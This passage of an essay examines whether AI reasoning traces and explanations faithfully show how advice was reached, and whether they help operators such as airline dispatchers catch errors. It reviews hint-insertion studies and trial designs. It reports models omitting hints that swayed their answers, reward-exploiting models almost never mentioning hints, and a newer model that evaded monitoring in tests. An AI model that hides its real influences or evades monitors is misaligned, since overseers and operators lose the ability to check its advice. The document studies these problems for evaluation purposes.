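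Kühn and Birk ask whether such explanations deceive the user. They accept that developers need the real trace, but argue that users mainly want to know whether the plan is good, and that a tool independent of the planner can criticise it. This defence is reasonable, but RIETO is less independent than it suggests. RIETO and the planner share a knowledge base, so one wrong rule could produce both a bad plan and a justification for it. RIETO is also designed to favour rules that agree with the plan when it answers "why?". A user who wants to see the rules on both sides has to ask another question. "Info?" lists every rule that applies to the job and bears on that part of the plan, including any that point to a different value. "Why not?" compares the planner's value with one the user proposes.

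Barzilay and colleagues also objected on practical grounds that a separate explainer repeats much of the expert system's work. In their own program, which advises software engineers on security, the expert system fills in a simplified model of the field while it reasons, and the explanation uses that model. This keeps the explanation connected to the actual reasoning without printing every step.

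### Inserting a hint

A language model's reasoning trace looks like a line of reasoning because it comes before the answer, proceeds in steps and often includes false starts. It can affect the answer, since the model generates each new piece of text from what came before. But the trace can also leave out something in the question that influenced the answer, or include steps that made no difference to it. Researchers test for both by changing the question or the trace and seeing what happens.

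Suppose a dispatcher asks a language model to choose between Hanover and Bremen, and it chooses Hanover. She asks again, adding only that the duty manager prefers Bremen. If the model now chooses Bremen and its trace discusses only runways and weather, the trace has left out what changed the advice.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method, adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and counting how often the trace acknowledged a hint that the model had used. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives that study's rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

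Young repeated the test on twelve newer or comparable models whose developers have published them for anyone to run. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model one of 498 academic questions, each with four possible answers, and record its choice.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model has switched to the hinted answer.
4. Have another language model judge whether the trace acknowledges relying on the hint.

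Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the judge found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It had almost no relation to the number of parameters a model used, a rough measure of its size, but it varied a good deal with the type of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Cases where the answer changed | Trace acknowledged the hint |
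|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It changed too few answers to be worth comparing.)

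The two lowest rates are for the hints that most resemble ordinary work. A dispatcher may well tell a program what a senior colleague thinks, or what the program itself recommended an hour ago. She would want to know if either influenced the advice, because advice that repeats her colleague's opinion doesn't give her a second opinion.

The percentages depend heavily on how one counts. Young also tried a method that first searched the trace for keywords, such as "professor", and used a panel of judges only when it found none. For the professor hint, this method gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%. Evidently many traces mentioned the professor in ways the judge did not count as relying on him. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Rates from different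 tests are therefore hard to compare.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also points out that a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so a single run proves little. Young used the least random setting but asked each question only once without a hint. Suppose that a model changes its answer by chance on 6% of repeats, and that a third of those changes land on the hinted option. Then in 2% of runs the hint would seem to have influenced the answer when it had not, and a trace that did not mention it would be accurate. This would hardly matter for the professor hint, where the answer switched in 34% of runs. For the earlier-conversation hint, the answer switched in only 11%, so nearly a fifth of the apparent cases of influence would be false, and the true rate of acknowledgement would be about 44%, not 35.5%. Asking each question several times without a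 hint would show how large this effect is.

Leaving out an influence is also different from inventing a reason. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A trace might show the system's real comparison of the two runways but omit the manager's preference, which tipped a close decision at the end. This is only partly reassuring for an operator, since the omitted preference decided the matter.

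### Cutting or altering the trace

Researchers use the hint test to look for influences missing from the trace. To test whether the steps in the trace affect the answer, they change the trace. In experiments on Claude models that Young summarises, Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them.

For the Hamburg flight, a tester would first save the model's trace and its recommendation of Hanover. She would then delete everything after the second step and have the model answer at once. If it still recommends Hanover, it didn't need the later steps to reach that answer. Next she would restore the trace, change "fuel for 50 minutes" to "fuel for 15 minutes", and let the model continue. Hanover is 20 minutes away, so a model that was relying on this line should now reject Hanover. Finally, she would reword the trace without changing its meaning. If the answer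 changes, the model was responding to something other than the meaning a reader would find in the text.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may have noticed that 15 contradicted the figure in the question and gone back to 50, as a careful dispatcher would. A tester can rule this out by reading how the trace continues, or by changing the figure in both places. Lanham and colleagues found that the influence of the trace varied substantially between tasks, so a buyer can infer little about flight diversions from a good result on arithmetic.

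Part of a trace can be faithful by design. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code, or another formal notation, and ordinary software then solves it. If the dispatcher sees the fuel calculation that the software ran, she sees the steps that produced the figure. As with XPLAIN, the connection between the steps and the figure comes from how the system works, not from a description written afterwards. The model may still have set up the wrong calculation, and many questions can't be turned into code.

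### Comparing the trace with what users see

Operators often don't see the full trace. The product may show a summary of it, or only the answer with a few lines of reasons. Young searched both the traces and the final answers for words associated with each hint. On average, about 87.5% of the traces contained such words, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

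Young's conclusion that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement goes further than the evidence. The prompt asked for one answer to a multiple-choice question, and a short reply leaves out most of what came before it. The word search was also crude, as the result for the professor hint showed. But whatever the cause, an approver who tests the full trace and finds it informative has learned little about the three lines on the dispatcher's screen.

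Access to the trace may also become less useful as models change. Monitorability is how well someone can detect what a model is doing by reading its trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the trace.

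These findings concern misconduct, so a dispatcher can't use them to estimate how often the reasons given for an ordinary diversion are the real ones. But they do show that monitorability can fall from one version of a product to the next even when the newer model behaves better, so test results for an old version shouldn't automatically carry over to a new one.

### When an unfaithful explanation is good enough

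Fok and Weld consider faithfulness "largely irrelevant" to someone making a single decision, as long as the explanation lets her verify the advice. They cite Daniel Kahneman's observation that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and only afterwards work out an argument for it. The argument is an unfaithful account of how they reached the answer, but it is good enough for a listener who can check it. By contrast, a printout of every numerical weight in a large statistical model would be faithful, but nobody could use it.

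When an operator can check advice completely, it doesn't matter whether the reasoning shown produced it. If a path drawn through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the operator doesn't need to know how the program found it. The same is true of a proof, or of a fuel calculation with trustworthy inputs. In these cases a justification constructed afterward is good enough, and making it easier to check is more useful than making it faithful to how the system reached the advice.

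But operators can usually check only part of the advice, and then the real reason can matter even in a single case. The dispatcher still has to rely on the planner for the claim that Hanover is the best of dozens of airports. If she learned that the planner chose Hanover for its low handling fees, she would have good reason to look at the others. Fok and Weld themselves mention a program that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a blemish outside the lung. This should raise concern, as they think, but only if the highlight shows what the program used. If the highlight is unfaithful, the doctor may reject a sound diagnosis because of a mark that had nothing to do with it.

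The case for faithfulness is stronger over many decisions. A dispatcher who works with a planner for years forms expectations about where it will go wrong. Suppose it recommends Hanover on ten wet nights, each time displaying a line about the long runway. She concludes that it accounts for runway length in the rain, and stops checking. But the planner has been choosing Hanover for its low fees. When Hanover raises them, the planner starts recommending an airport with a shorter runway, and she doesn't notice because she no longer checks. Every explanation she read was true and easy to verify. Fok and Weld limit their claim to isolated decisions, and accept that faithful explanations can help people learn a system's abilities over time and may be useful for debugging and audits.

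There is some evidence that models' explanations do help predict their behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models tried to predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The conclusion was the same for reasoning traces as for explanations written for users.

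This is good evidence that the explanations contain real information about how the models decide. But about two-thirds of the wrong predictions remained uncorrected, and the predictors were programs, which, unlike people, don't get tired or bored reading long explanations. Prediction also doesn't always require a faithful explanation. A list of the planner's past mistakes might show that it does badly when braking reports are old, without explaining how it reasons. If the purpose is to help operators anticipate failures, evaluators should measure whether operators can anticipate them.

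Faithfulness matters most when someone needs to know whether a particular factor influenced the advice. For example, an airline may prohibit its planner from using handling fees to choose a diversion airport in an emergency, and an auditor may need to know whether the planner used them anyway. Checking that each diversion was safe would not show this, because a planner that uses fees can still choose safe airports. A faithful explanation would show it, but the auditor could also find out without trusting any explanation, by changing the fees and running the case again.

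### What to ask a supplier to demonstrate

The supplier should first state where the text on the operator's screen comes from. It may be a record of steps the software ran, a model's full trace, a summary of that trace, or an argument written after the system had chosen its advice. Any of these can be useful, but a supplier who offers an argument written afterward should have to show that operators can check it, and should not call it the system's reasoning.

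The next demonstration is a version of the hint test on the buyer's own cases. The buyer chooses factors that might sway the system, including some that ought not to, such as fees or a manager's opinion, and doesn't reveal them to the supplier in advance. The supplier runs each case several times unchanged, to measure how much the advice varies by chance, and then several times with the factor added. The results should show how often the factor changed the advice and how often the operator's display failed to mention the factor in those cases.

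To compare models, a buyer needs to know both how often hints change a model's answers and how often the model acknowledges them. In Young's experiment, two models had similar rates of acknowledgement, 73.1% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 68.3% for Qwen3.5-27B. But hints changed MiniMax's answer in about 20% of runs and Qwen's in about 45%, so an unacknowledged hint changed the answer in roughly 5% of runs with MiniMax and 14% with Qwen.

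The number of cases matters too. If the display mentions the factor in all of 10 cases where it changed the advice, the true rate of omission could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 60 cases and no omissions, that upper limit falls to about 5%. If the factor changes the advice in three runs out of ten, finding 60 such cases takes about 200 runs.

A supplier who claims that a trace shows the actual reasoning should cut and alter some traces while the buyer watches. To test a claim that explanations help operators anticipate errors, one group of operators should study past cases with the explanations and another group should study the same cases without them. Both groups should then predict what the system will recommend in new cases, including some it gets wrong.

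These tests have to use the product as operators will have it, with the same model, instructions and display. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites experiments in which asking a model for an explanation made its answers less accurate, so accuracy figures from a version that gives no explanations may not apply. The contract should require the supplier to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, and to keep the buyer's chosen factors out of any training material.

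## Testing whether an explanation informs or only persuades

Even if a supplier proves that an explanation gives a planning system's real reasons, the explanation may not help a dispatcher catch the system's mistakes. To test whether it helps, researchers have to compare dispatchers' decisions with and without the explanation, counting right and wrong advice separately. The explanation informs if it raises acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice, and merely persuades if it raises both by the same amount.

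Suppose a planner is right 80% of the time and an airline tries out two explanations, with these invented results.

| | Accept right advice | Accept wrong advice | Accept overall | Decide correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66% | 66% |
| Explanation A | 80% | 40% | 72% | 76% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 60% | 76% | 72% |

Explanation A informs, while B only persuades, because B raises acceptance of correct and incorrect advice by ten points each. B produces the most agreement, so an airline that measured agreement would choose it. B also leads to more correct decisions than no explanation. When a planner is right far more often than it is wrong, anything that makes dispatchers accept more of its advice will increase correct decisions, even if it doesn't help them judge the advice.

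A test of whether explanations inform people must compare advice given with an explanation to advice given without one. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants followed right advice far more often than wrong advice. That alone doesn't show that the explanations informed them, because people can often tell good advice from bad to some extent without an explanation.

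Percentage points can also mislead when people accept very little advice or nearly all of it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed advice-taking with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to accept. In a simple version, each recommendation gives the dispatcher an impression of how sound it is, and she accepts it if that impression is above some threshold. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some right ones. An explanation that only persuades lowers her threshold.

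Imagine that she accepts 31% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice, and that a lower threshold raises these to 50% and 16%. The gap has grown from 24 to 34 points although she is no better at telling the two apart. The usual measure of that ability is

d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Here d′ is about 1 both before and after. When acceptance rates are nearer the middle, as in most of the experiments described here, the gap in percentage points and d′ usually point the same way, but a trial should report both.

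Trust ratings can't replace either measure. An operator usually doesn't know when advice is wrong, so a convincing explanation of wrong advice can raise both her trust and her acceptance. Ratings can also rise while behaviour stays the same. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations, and four of them linked explanations to greater trust and willingness to act on the advice, but the explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on, a possible drawback that a satisfaction survey would have missed.

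### The explanation effect

Early designers considered persuasion one of the purposes of an explanation. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, list four functions of explanations in medical programs: helping developers find faults, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading users that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching users what they don't know. Persuasion is useful when unexpected advice is right. But advice can also be unexpected because the program has made a mistake, and the physician's surprise may then be the best sign she has of the error.

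In Ye and Johnson's 1995 experiment, auditors found an expert system's conclusion more likely after they considered its explanation. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. Thinking through how something could be true can make it seem more likely even when it is false, which gives designers a reason to worry. One plausible cause is that people following an explanation toward one conclusion aren't looking for alternatives.

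Ye and Johnson would have needed to include some wrong conclusions, explained as carefully as the right ones, to separate this effect from real learning. If the explanations had raised the auditors' belief in both equally, the auditors would have been responding to the presence of an explanation rather than to how good its reasons were.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. A language model, GPT-4o, gave them predictions that were right about 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. Others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

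Explanations made people rely more on the predictions, both right and wrong, and accuracy did not detectably change (p = 0.44). Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive styles may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Persuasion may have little effect on overall accuracy, so the lack of a detectable change does not rule it out. For example, if acceptance of right and wrong predictions each rises by 5 percentage points and the system is right 70% of the time, correct decisions increase by only 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which an experiment can easily miss.

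### Exam answers with arguments for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested the kinds of explanation that users of language models see. They took problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam and recruited high school graduates, who would know the basic science but mostly could not solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Participants earned three dollars plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

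Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other groups each saw the answer with either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. A second model wrote the arguments after seeing the answer. For the one-sided version, the second model was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

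Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers that people accepted, called recall, and the share of accepted answers that were right, called precision. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is

recall × (1 − precision) / precision.

When people saw only the answer, recall was 60.9% and precision 53.3%, so they accepted about 53% of the wrong answers (60.9% × 46.7 / 53.3). The same calculation gives the other rows.

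| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 8 | 53.8% |
| With summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 13 | 56.2% |
| With argument for | 75% | 58% | 17 | 58.3% |
| With full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 | 60.4% |
| With arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2, so it helped them tell the two apart. It widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the two-sided explanation did, which is why people were equally accurate with either. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only two-sided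 explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper also makes a narrower claim, that only the two-sided explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. The summary did both too, though by small margins. A second table in the paper gives slightly different rates, in which people accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with the trace and 54.2% with the answer alone. By those figures, the trace did both as well.

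These differences are very uncertain, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Treating the judgements as independent gives a rough margin of error of plus or minus 14 points for the 6-point drop in acceptance of wrong answers with two-sided explanations, and 13 points for the 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers with the trace. The true margins are probably wider, because judgements by the same person or about the same problem tend to be similar.

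If the figures did hold up, the choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation would depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation led people to accept about 8 fewer of every 100 wrong answers and to reject about 8 more of every 100 right ones. When half of the answers are wrong, the two-sided explanation is better if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If the system were right 90% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, because there would be nine right answers for every wrong one.

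The printed example of a two-sided explanation suggests why people might reject correct answers. The model's answer to a calculus problem was correct, so the case against it listed possible mistakes that the model had not made, such as forgetting to halve the result. A reader who could not do the calculus could not tell that the model had avoided these mistakes, and would have had similar grounds to doubt any answer.

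The study also shows that ratings are a poor measure of usefulness. People found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full trace. But a different model wrote the one-sided argument, which described nothing the first model had done.

People judged 86.7% of the answers to be right when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7% against 55.8%). A muddled trace may have alerted them that the answer was likely to be wrong. That would also explain why the summary informed people less than the full trace, since summarising removes much of the muddle. But people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer.

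### When the operator knows more than the system

Participants who can't solve a calculus problem have to rely on the explanation. But a dispatcher often has her own knowledge, for example that the parking stands at Hanover are full. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether shown reasoning makes people use such knowledge less in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*.

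In one experiment, 752 people recruited online acted as hiring managers. Each applicant had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right decision, weighting personality fit at 1.5, experience at 1.2 and education at 1. Participants worked from ten past decisions and had help from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For the first 20 applicants, participants and the system had only the ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the system did not have it. For each applicant, participants decided alone, saw the system's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, only a message that the system was thinking. Another saw one line of reasoning, and the third saw three lines that all led to the same recommendation.

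| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the system, extra knowledge | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with extra knowledge | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The gains were significantly smaller with brief reasoning (p = 0.042) and extensive reasoning (p = 0.002) than without reasoning. This is more striking because participants had to decide alone first, so they couldn't skip forming their own view. Still, people who saw extensive reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of their extra knowledge.

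The smaller gains, which Chen, Gao and Liang interpret as a sign that reasoning crowds out what people know, come partly from higher accuracy in the first phase. The gain is accuracy in the second phase minus accuracy in the first, so it shrinks if people do worse in the second phase or better in the first. The researchers say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when following the system was a good idea.

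The agreement rates are better evidence for their interpretation. Once people had the extra rating, agreement fell by 11.5 points in the group shown no reasoning, but by only 8.7 and 9.0 points in the other two. However, these rates still combine right and wrong recommendations. A more direct test would compare how often each group overrode a wrong recommendation when the applicant's personality rating should have reversed it.

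The dispatcher faces the same danger. A paragraph about Hanover's runway and weather may be sound on both points, but following it takes attention she needs to consider whether the full parking stands matter more. The participants knew exactly which fact the system lacked, and some still gave it too little weight. An operator who has to work out for herself what the system lacks may do worse.

### Missing steps and confident wording

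An operator could protect herself from a bad explanation by finding the fault in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how well people do this when a model judges whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text is morally acceptable. They took explanations they had checked for errors and introduced one of three faults: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. In the current version of the study, 800 people each saw a single explanation and reported whether it contained an error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system with similar judgements.

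| Fault in the explanation | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People failed to notice most of the missing steps. An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to know what should be there. The dispatcher might immediately notice that an explanation gives two different figures for fuel, but not that another never mentions braking. Omissions were also the most common fault in unaltered explanations written by six current models.

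Trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82). Among people who saw a faulty explanation, those who missed the fault gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as for a sound explanation, while those who found it gave 1.99. People who liked the verdict may have stopped checking, but people who disliked it may also have looked harder for faults, or reported one because they disagreed. Park and colleagues do not claim to have shown that agreement reduces attention.

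The researchers also varied the wording of the explanations. People reported an error in 50.4% of cautiously worded explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. A supplier who measured only trust would conclude that confident wording was harmless.

These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, since the average for the faulty ones alone would be about 58%. Confident wording could therefore have reduced false alarms as well as real discoveries, which would mean that it made people less willing to object rather than less able to find faults. But it probably did hide some real faults, because the drop was largest for missing steps. To measure how many, a researcher would compare the rates of real discoveries and false alarms separately for each tone, as the inform-or-persuade test does for acceptance.

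The same comparison helps when a company uses a language model to screen explanations for faults. With one set of instructions, a model found 79% of the missing steps and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. With instructions aimed specifically at missing steps, it found 90% of them but wrongly flagged 50% of sound explanations. Its d′ fell, which means it had become worse at telling sound explanations from faulty ones.

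### How a better total can hide worse judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how a total can mislead. In the study, 240 people with some experience of buying used cars judged whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high. A language model, GPT-5.1, gave its own verdict based on photographs and technical data, and was right 75% of the time. There were four groups of 60 participants: one saw only this verdict, one also saw a written explanation, one also saw separate verdicts that the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the data alone, and one saw both additions.

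People accepted right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them (p = 0.007). They also accepted wrong advice slightly more often with explanations, 62.3% of the time against 60.0%, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.515). Overall, the share of correct decisions was 2.9 percentage points higher with explanations.

Whether such a change improves the total depends on how often the system is right. If *p* is that share, and acceptance of right and wrong advice rises by R and W points, the total improves when

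*p* × R > (1 − *p*) × W, or *p* > W / (R + W).

For explanations, R is 4.7 and W is 2.3, so total accuracy improves whenever the system is right more than about a third of the time. For an explanation that only persuades, R equals W, so total accuracy improves whenever the system is right more than half the time. Most systems that anyone would deploy meet that condition, so a purely persuasive explanation of their advice will pass a test based on total accuracy.

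| What people saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Correct decisions | Total improves if the system is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% | +2.9 points | 33% |
| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 58.1% → 64.2% | +2.2 points | 55% |
| Separate verdicts that agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 62.5% → 75.0% | +3.8 points | 58% |

The last row has the largest increase in correct decisions, even though the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong advice narrowed from 8.3 to 5.0 points. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed, so agreement gave no information about whether the advice was right. People took agreement as confirmation anyway. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference.

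Mishra and colleagues conclude that neither explanations nor separate verdicts improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. That is reasonable for the verdicts, but the evidence on explanations is inconclusive. The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, but each person saw only about four pieces of wrong advice, so there was too little data overall to detect a modest difference. Judging by the point estimates alone, explanations slightly helped people tell right advice from wrong.

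A participant who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time. The most accurate of the four groups, which saw both additions, was right 66.9% of the time, so none of them achieved complementary performance.

### How to run a trial

A trial should recruit the people who will use the system. Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts could resist a system's reasoning because they are confident in their own knowledge, or find it more convincing because it uses their field's jargon. Results from students and online workers can't show which will happen. Berger and colleagues reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and found that explanations brought no improvement over advice alone.

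The airline then needs cases with a known right answer. It could take old flights and ask experienced dispatchers to choose the best diversion from what was known at the time, without seeing the planner's choice or how the flight turned out. Mishra and colleagues similarly had three independent experts value the cars without seeing the model's advice. The wrong advice in the trial should be mistakes the planner really made, each with the explanation the product generates for it, because invented mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

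A planner that is right 95% of the time would make only one mistake in 20 cases, so the trial needs a larger share of wrong advice than real operation. One case in four is a workable compromise, though dispatchers who see that many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The airline can recalculate the total for the planner's real accuracy, but it can't assume that acceptance rates would stay the same. A longer simulator run with fewer mistakes would show whether they do.

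A test needs at least three displays. The first shows only the advice, the second adds the system's confidence, and the third also adds the explanation. Without the second display, the test could credit the explanation with an effect that the confidence figure produces by itself. An explanation that can't improve on that figure isn't worth the time it takes to read. NASA's pilots changed how much they looked up when they saw a probability, and adding reasons made no significant further difference.

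Each dispatcher should use all three displays on different cases, in varying order. The airline should also vary which display goes with which case, so that the easy cases don't all end up with the explanation.

Dispatchers in the trial should have their usual information and work under their usual time pressure. Palod and colleagues chose people who could not verify the answers, which isolated the effect of the explanation. But an airline needs to know what happens when its dispatchers can call the tower, because an explanation may stop them from calling. The trial should therefore record the calls as well as the decisions.

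Knowing what a dispatcher would have chosen alone also helps, because accepting advice she already agreed with is little evidence of how she judged it. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the system adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. But asking people for a decision first can make them stick to it. The airline could ask first in only some cases and check whether dispatchers accept advice at a different rate in the rest.

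The decisions need to have consequences for the people making them, because people in the maze experiments over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. Dispatchers might earn a bonus that falls more for an unsafe diversion than for a needless delay, or have to defend a few of their decisions to a senior colleague.

Even a well-designed trial can be too small. Suppose 40 dispatchers each work through 24 cases with each of three displays, and the advice is wrong in six of each 24. That gives 240 decisions about wrong advice per display. If dispatchers accept around 60% of wrong advice and their decisions are independent, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 percentage points between two displays. It would probably miss a difference of 5 points, so the airline should report the range of effects consistent with the results, not just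 whether the difference was statistically significant.

Finally, the airline should weight the errors by what they cost. If rejecting right advice costs M and accepting wrong advice costs L, an explanation reduces the average cost when

*p* × R × M > (1 − *p*) × W × L.

For the explanations of used-car prices, with the system right 75% of the time, benefit and harm balance when L, the loss from accepting wrong advice, is about six times M. If L is larger than that, the explanations do more harm than good, even though they increase the number of correct decisions. If the system were right 95% of the time and the explanations changed acceptance by the same amounts, benefit and harm would balance when L was about 39 times M.

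These limits depend heavily on the small change in acceptance of wrong advice, which the experiment measured imprecisely. At the unfavourable end of the 95% interval that Mishra and colleagues report, acceptance of wrong advice rose by roughly 8 points instead of 2. The explanations would then do more harm than good once accepting wrong advice was about 1.7 times as bad as rejecting right advice. That ratio could easily be far higher for a dispatcher's wrong diversion, so the airline should decide before the trial how large an increase in accepted mistakes it would tolerate, and leave the explanation out if the results can't rule out a larger one.

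## What to do when the advice cannot be checked

A trial can show an airline how often its dispatchers accept wrong advice, but a dispatcher at work doesn't know whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Calling the tower and adding up the fuel won't tell her whether the storm will stay clear of Hanover. She still has to decide, and other people will later ask whether she decided well.

### Judging a decision by its outcome or by its strategy

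Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of judging whether an operator relied on advice appropriately. Under outcome-graded reliance, she acted appropriately if she accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Under strategy-graded reliance, she acted appropriately if she accepted advice from a system she could expect to outperform her, and rejected it otherwise.

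They prefer the second definition, and their main example is persuasive. A person who is right 60% of the time gets advice from a system that is right 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for her to follow the system when she is unsure, but under the outcome-graded definition, her decision is inappropriate in the one case in 100,000 where the system is wrong. They also imagine two identical loan applications. The system predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. Judged by outcomes, the loan officer was right to accept one prediction and wrong to accept the other, although she had no way to tell the applications apart.

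Experiments that count over-reliance and under-reliance judge each decision by its outcome. This does little harm when researchers compare displays over hundreds of decisions, because luck tends to even out, but it is a poor way to judge a single decision. If an airline reprimands dispatchers whenever accepted advice goes wrong, but never asks what they lost by rejecting good advice, they will learn to reject advice.

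Judging by strategy is also difficult, because it depends on what the operator could expect given the information she considered. If she considers only average records, she will always follow either her own judgment or the system's, whichever has the better record, and the pair can't outperform that one alone. To do better, she has to use something about the case or the advice. For example, a planner might almost never recommend an unnecessary diversion but sometimes fail to recommend a necessary one. A dispatcher who knows this can readily accept "divert" and look harder at "continue".

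### How likely the advice has to be right

Even if the system is more reliable than the operator, its advice may not be good enough to accept. Suppose the planner suggests a shortcut through a gap in a line of storms. If the gap stays open, the airline gains 1 unit. If it closes, the aircraft has to turn back and the airline loses 5. Staying on the original route gains and loses nothing. If *p* is the chance that the advice is right, the shortcut is worth taking when

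*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 5 > 0, or *p* > 5/6,

which is about 83%. At 80%, the shortcut would lose an average of 0.2 units per flight, so the dispatcher should decline it, although it would work four times in five. At 90%, it would gain an average of 0.4. If she picked gaps herself and was right 60% of the time, she would lose an average of 1.4. With 80% advice, then, the planner is better at this than she is, and she should still stay on the original route.

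The threshold also depends on what happens if she declines. If right advice gains G, wrong advice loses L and the alternative is worth V on average, she should accept when

*p* > (L + V) / (L + G).

If the original route has become slow enough to lose 1 unit, V is −1 and the threshold falls to 4/6, or 67%, so the same 80% advice is now worth taking. A supplier therefore can't build one acceptance threshold into a product that will suit every flight.

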